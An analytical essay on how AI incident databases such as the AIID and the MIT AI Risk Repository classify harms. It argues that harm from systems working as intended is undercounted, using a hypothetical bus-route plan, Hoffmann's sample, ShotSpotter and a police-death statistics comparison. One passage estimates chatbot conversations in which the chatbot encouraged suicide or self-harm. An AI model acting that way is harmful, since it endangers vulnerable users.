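Suppose fifty councils adopt plans like the bus plan, and in each town a dialysis patient falls ill. In forty towns nobody connects the illness with the software, so no database records it. Editors create records for the other ten. Coders classify six of those as system failures and leave the cause blank for the other four because the news reports barely mention it. A legislator who searches for harm from systems that worked as intended finds none of the fifty cases.

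The forty cases are missing, the six are miscoded and the four are uncoded. A new category could give the legislator up to ten cases if somebody applied it, but it would not add the forty that are missing.

### Hoffmann's 48 undetermined incidents

Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents gives some idea of how much coding alone can hide. She linked 89 (44.5%) to AI failures. In 48 (24%), she could not tell harm by design from misuse. Because the sample was random, these shares also estimate the shares in the whole database at the time, with 95% intervals of roughly 38% to 51% for failures and 19% to 30% for the undetermined incidents.

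The 48 put limits on what anyone can say about harm by design. Let *c* be the number of incidents that Hoffmann confirmed as harm by design. The share is lowest if all 48 were really misuse and highest if none were:

lowest share = *c* / 200

highest share = (*c* + 48) / 200

The two ends of the range are always 24 percentage points apart. With no confirmed cases, the range would be 0% to 24%, and sampling error would raise the upper end to about 30%. Every ten confirmed cases raise both ends by five points.

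The 24-point gap would probably remain even if a sample ten times as large cut the sampling error by about two-thirds, because the gap comes from what reporters leave out. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told TIME that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but omit "what tools were used to create the scam".

Even the highest share may be too low, because Hoffmann classified borderline incidents as unintentional by default. Some of them may have been harm by design, and those would be missing from the 48. Hoffmann doesn't say how many incidents were classified this way.

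An incident can have several mechanisms, so subtracting 89 and 48 from 200 does not show that 63 incidents had some other cause. The 44.5% figure likewise covers every incident in which a failure played a part, including those that also had other mechanisms.

Both of Hoffmann's unknowns concern who meant harm more than whether the system worked. A fake sexual image is what its maker wanted, whether the developer built the app for that purpose or tried to prevent it. The default rule moves cases between harm by design and integration harm, and the system usually works as intended in both. Counting systems that did what their operators wanted would therefore avoid much of the uncertainty, but not all of it, because Hoffmann's misuse category includes outsiders who exploit somebody else's system. The count would also group the bus plan with many deepfakes, so the legislator would need another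 field to find it.

### Two charts, two leading causes

Hoffmann calls AI failures "by far the dominant cause of harm" in her sample. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which draws on the same database, malicious actors are the largest domain and system failures come second. A government might fund testing if it relied on Hoffmann's chart, but fraud prevention if it relied on the tracker.

Much of the difference could come from where the two schemes draw their boundaries. Hoffmann counts biased output and false statements by chatbots as failures, whereas MIT has separate domains for discrimination and misinformation. MIT's domain for malicious actors, on the other hand, combines many cases that Hoffmann divides between harm by design and misuse. Ten invented incidents show the effect:

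| Incidents | Hoffmann's mechanism | MIT domain |
|---|---|---|
| Four deepfake scams | One harm by design, one misuse, two undetermined | Malicious actors |
| Two crashes by faulty driver-assistance systems | AI failure | System failures |
| Two hiring tools biased against women | AI failure | Discrimination |
| One chatbot that invents a criminal record for a politician | AI failure | Misinformation |
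| One scheduling tool that makes shifts unpredictable | Integration harm | Socioeconomic |

Failures are the largest category under Hoffmann's scheme, with five of the ten incidents. Under MIT's scheme, the largest category is malicious actors, with four, and system failures account for only two. The counts could differ this way even if the coders agreed on every fact about all ten incidents.

The mix of recorded incidents also changes over time. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of each year's incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share from lack of capability or robustness fell. Hoffmann sampled a database of about 1,200 incidents, which had grown to 1,460 by the time of *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The newer records probably raise the tracker's share of incidents involving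 malicious actors. Scams and consumer fraud with synthetic media were the largest category in the AI Incident Database's (2026) roundup of incidents from early 2026.

Sampling error could also explain some of the gap, since the true share of failures might be about seven points higher or lower than Hoffmann's figure. Differences between how a human analyst and a language model code incidents could explain some of it too. Coding the same 200 incidents under both schemes would show how much each factor contributes.

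Neither ranking shows much about systems that work as intended. The socioeconomic domain is the most likely place for many of them in MIT's scheme, and the MIT AI Risk Repository reports no more than three incidents there in any year, or at most 33 from 2015 to 2025. The number is low partly because of how incidents are coded. Naver's search rankings are in the domain, but Robodebt is classified under lack of capability. The number may also be low because few such cases are recorded, and the total can't show which reason matters more.

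Hoffmann's categories are open to similar doubts. One of her examples is NarxCare, a tool that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many states require them to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and patients in severe pain have struggled to get medication. Hoffmann classifies this as a failure of human oversight. It could equally be integration harm, because the doctors are responding predictably to the rules around the score, and the harm she describes doesn't depend on an error in it.

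An incident can also involve two deployed systems but get a code for only one. According to TIME, Reuters reported that Meta had projected that 10% of its revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the number "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents behind the report gave a distorted picture. If the projection was even partly right, a deepfake scam in a Facebook ad involves both the fraudster's video generator and an advertising system that earned money by delivering the video. Filing the incident under malicious actors records what the fraudster did, but a researcher looking for harms a platform had accepted would not find it.

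### Harm without an event

Because the AIID requires a specific event, Atherton and McGregor normally exclude aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. If a study finds only a statistical disparity, editors treat it as an "issue" until someone identifies the incidents behind it. The rule helps editors avoid counting the same harm twice, but it tends to exclude harm that is visible only in aggregate.

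In 2016, Chicago's police department introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation that found the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Officers checking possible gunshots could not respond to other emergency calls, so they reached those callers later and were less likely to arrest anyone. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm. Someone who waited longer for the police after a burglary could not have known that ShotSpotter was the reason. Researchers could see the delay only by comparing large numbers of calls.

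The harm to each person can also be too small to count. If 100,000 callers each wait one minute longer, they lose more than 69 days in total, but an editor would probably regard a single minute as an ordinary inconvenience. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to "use scale as a substitute for harm". The warning is sensible for service outages, which they have in mind, because thousands of people who cannot open a chatbot for an hour may only be annoyed. But an editor who applied it to the callers would ignore a real loss because it was spread across so many people.

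Some harms don't arise from a distinct event. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes, how overreliance on AI affects education, and how AI companions affect human relationships. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates one incident at a time, so it also misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

### Harm without a headline

Harm tied to a specific event must still pass through six steps to enter a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

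Cases drop out at every step, so differences in their chances of passing each step multiply. If a celebrity deepfake had an 80% chance of passing each of six steps and a lawful bus plan had a 50% chance, about 26% of the deepfakes (0.8⁶) but only 1.6% of the bus plans (0.5⁶) would end up in the database. If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold about 17 deepfakes for every bus plan.

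The paper's example of a harm that databases are unlikely to record is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. The lender may have been satisfied with the model throughout.

Attribution is particularly difficult for systems that work as intended. The paper defines that step as recognising the harm "as an AI failure". A resident who believes the council made a harsh decision has no failure to recognise, so she may never mention the route planner to a reporter. The wording may be only a slip, but people who think of incidents as breakdowns would naturally make it.

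Commercial practices that operators presumably want sometimes make the news. The AI Incident Database roundup lists three records under gambling, profiling and behavioural exploitation, including the alleged targeting of vulnerable gamblers. Such practices may be rare, or few gamblers may find out how companies profile them. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating a lack of records as evidence that nothing happened. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented compared with misuse, but none of the three can say how much is missing.

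### Getting a trend out of a biased record

The framework paper proposes a way to use incident records despite these gaps. A rising count can mean that people report more incidents, that more people use AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. To separate these explanations, an analyst starts with a question that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). For the bus plan, the analyst might ask, "Among dialysis patients in places where software has redrawn the bus network, how many miss a session each year because they have no bus?" This question applies whatever the council intended.

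The analyst then estimates the number of harms and the exposure, meaning opportunities for the harm, in each of two periods. Official figures are the best source. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics, or asks experts for a range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Incident databases mostly supply a minimum number of harms, since at least the recorded ones must have happened.

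Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the trends in the rate and the exposure determine the result:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-driving vehicles show why crash counts need to be compared with exposure, in this case the distance driven. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The result is "mitigating" because the rate fell from more than nine crashes per million miles to fewer than six.

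A second case concerns conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. A search of the AIID found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Some of the 2025 records covered whole groups of cases, so the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Estimates based on surveys and company figures were 2.4 million harmful conversations among US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. All conversations on these subjects, harmful or not, had tripled to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

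These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures about its own users to users of every other chatbot. A simulation of the uncertainty gave "mitigating" a probability of only 58.6%. Still, two records for an estimated 2.4 million conversations suggest that a database may capture very little of a harm that is private and widespread. For such harm, the paper recommends surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

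The method relies on biases that stay the same from one period to the next. If a database captures 1% of the harm from bus plans in both years, it will still get the trend right. If a scandal in one town leads reporters to look for similar cases and the captured share rises to 3%, the harm will appear to triple even though only the coverage has changed. Robodebt had that kind of publicity. The labels also leave out scale, so a harm that is "receding" can still be larger than one that is "escalating".

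The method works poorly for deliberate attacks. Attackers don't announce how many people they target, and failed attacks go unreported, so the paper classed both AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms and deepfake scams as "unclassifiable". Lawful deployments might be easier to classify, because the council knows which bus routes it cut and roughly how many people used them. The clinic also has a record of who missed a session, though it may not know whether the bus was the reason.

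### A category that missed half the deaths

Death statistics give some evidence of what a category can achieve by itself. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to code causes of death, has a code called "legal intervention" for deaths caused by law enforcement officers. Despite its name, the code applies whether or not the officer acted lawfully. In that respect it resembles a neutral category for the bus plan.

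*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019*, a 2021 *Lancet* paper from the Global Burden of Disease project, compared official US death records with three independent databases, which had collected cases largely from news reports and public records. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, and that the official records missed about 17,100 of these deaths (55.5%), although a code for such deaths existed throughout.

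Most of these people had death certificates, so their deaths were miscoded rather than missing. A coroner or medical examiner may leave police involvement off the certificate, and even when it is included, a coder may choose another cause, such as homicide. Some of the officials who fill in certificates work for the police or closely with them. A category for harm from AI systems that work as intended would have the same weakness if its coders depended on what operators chose to disclose.

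The code was still useful because it gave the researchers an official figure to check, which they needed to work out how many deaths the government was missing. They could also find those deaths elsewhere, because a police killing is a distinct event that local newspapers usually cover. Illnesses caused by a bus plan may appear in neither an official register nor the news, so an undercount would be much harder to measure.

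### Two views of where to spend the effort

People who think the missing category distorts conclusions want policy to cover more kinds of harm. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* recommends that developers and operators plan for all six mechanisms, and that governments set up an incident reporting regime. Hoffmann wants reporting to be mandatory and to include details of the AI system involved, which could make it possible to classify many of her 48 undetermined incidents. On this view, a government whose statistics show only failures and malicious actors will fund testing and fraud prevention but never ask whether the council consulted the clinic.

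Others can reply that relabelling ten cases is a poor use of money while forty more have no record. They would spend it on surveys, company data and estimates of exposure, and keep the labels short. People who want incident reporting to cover only failures could accept this too, as long as they don't cite low incident counts as proof that lawful harm is rare.

When the framework's researchers consulted 42 professionals who work on AI risk, the most common request beyond the project's own aims was for more incident data and better ways to filter and sort it. New laws may not provide much of either. Under the EU AI Act, reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and the Californian and New York laws do not require public disclosure. Researchers outside government might never see how many cases like the bus plan were reported, even if an official form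 had the right category for them.
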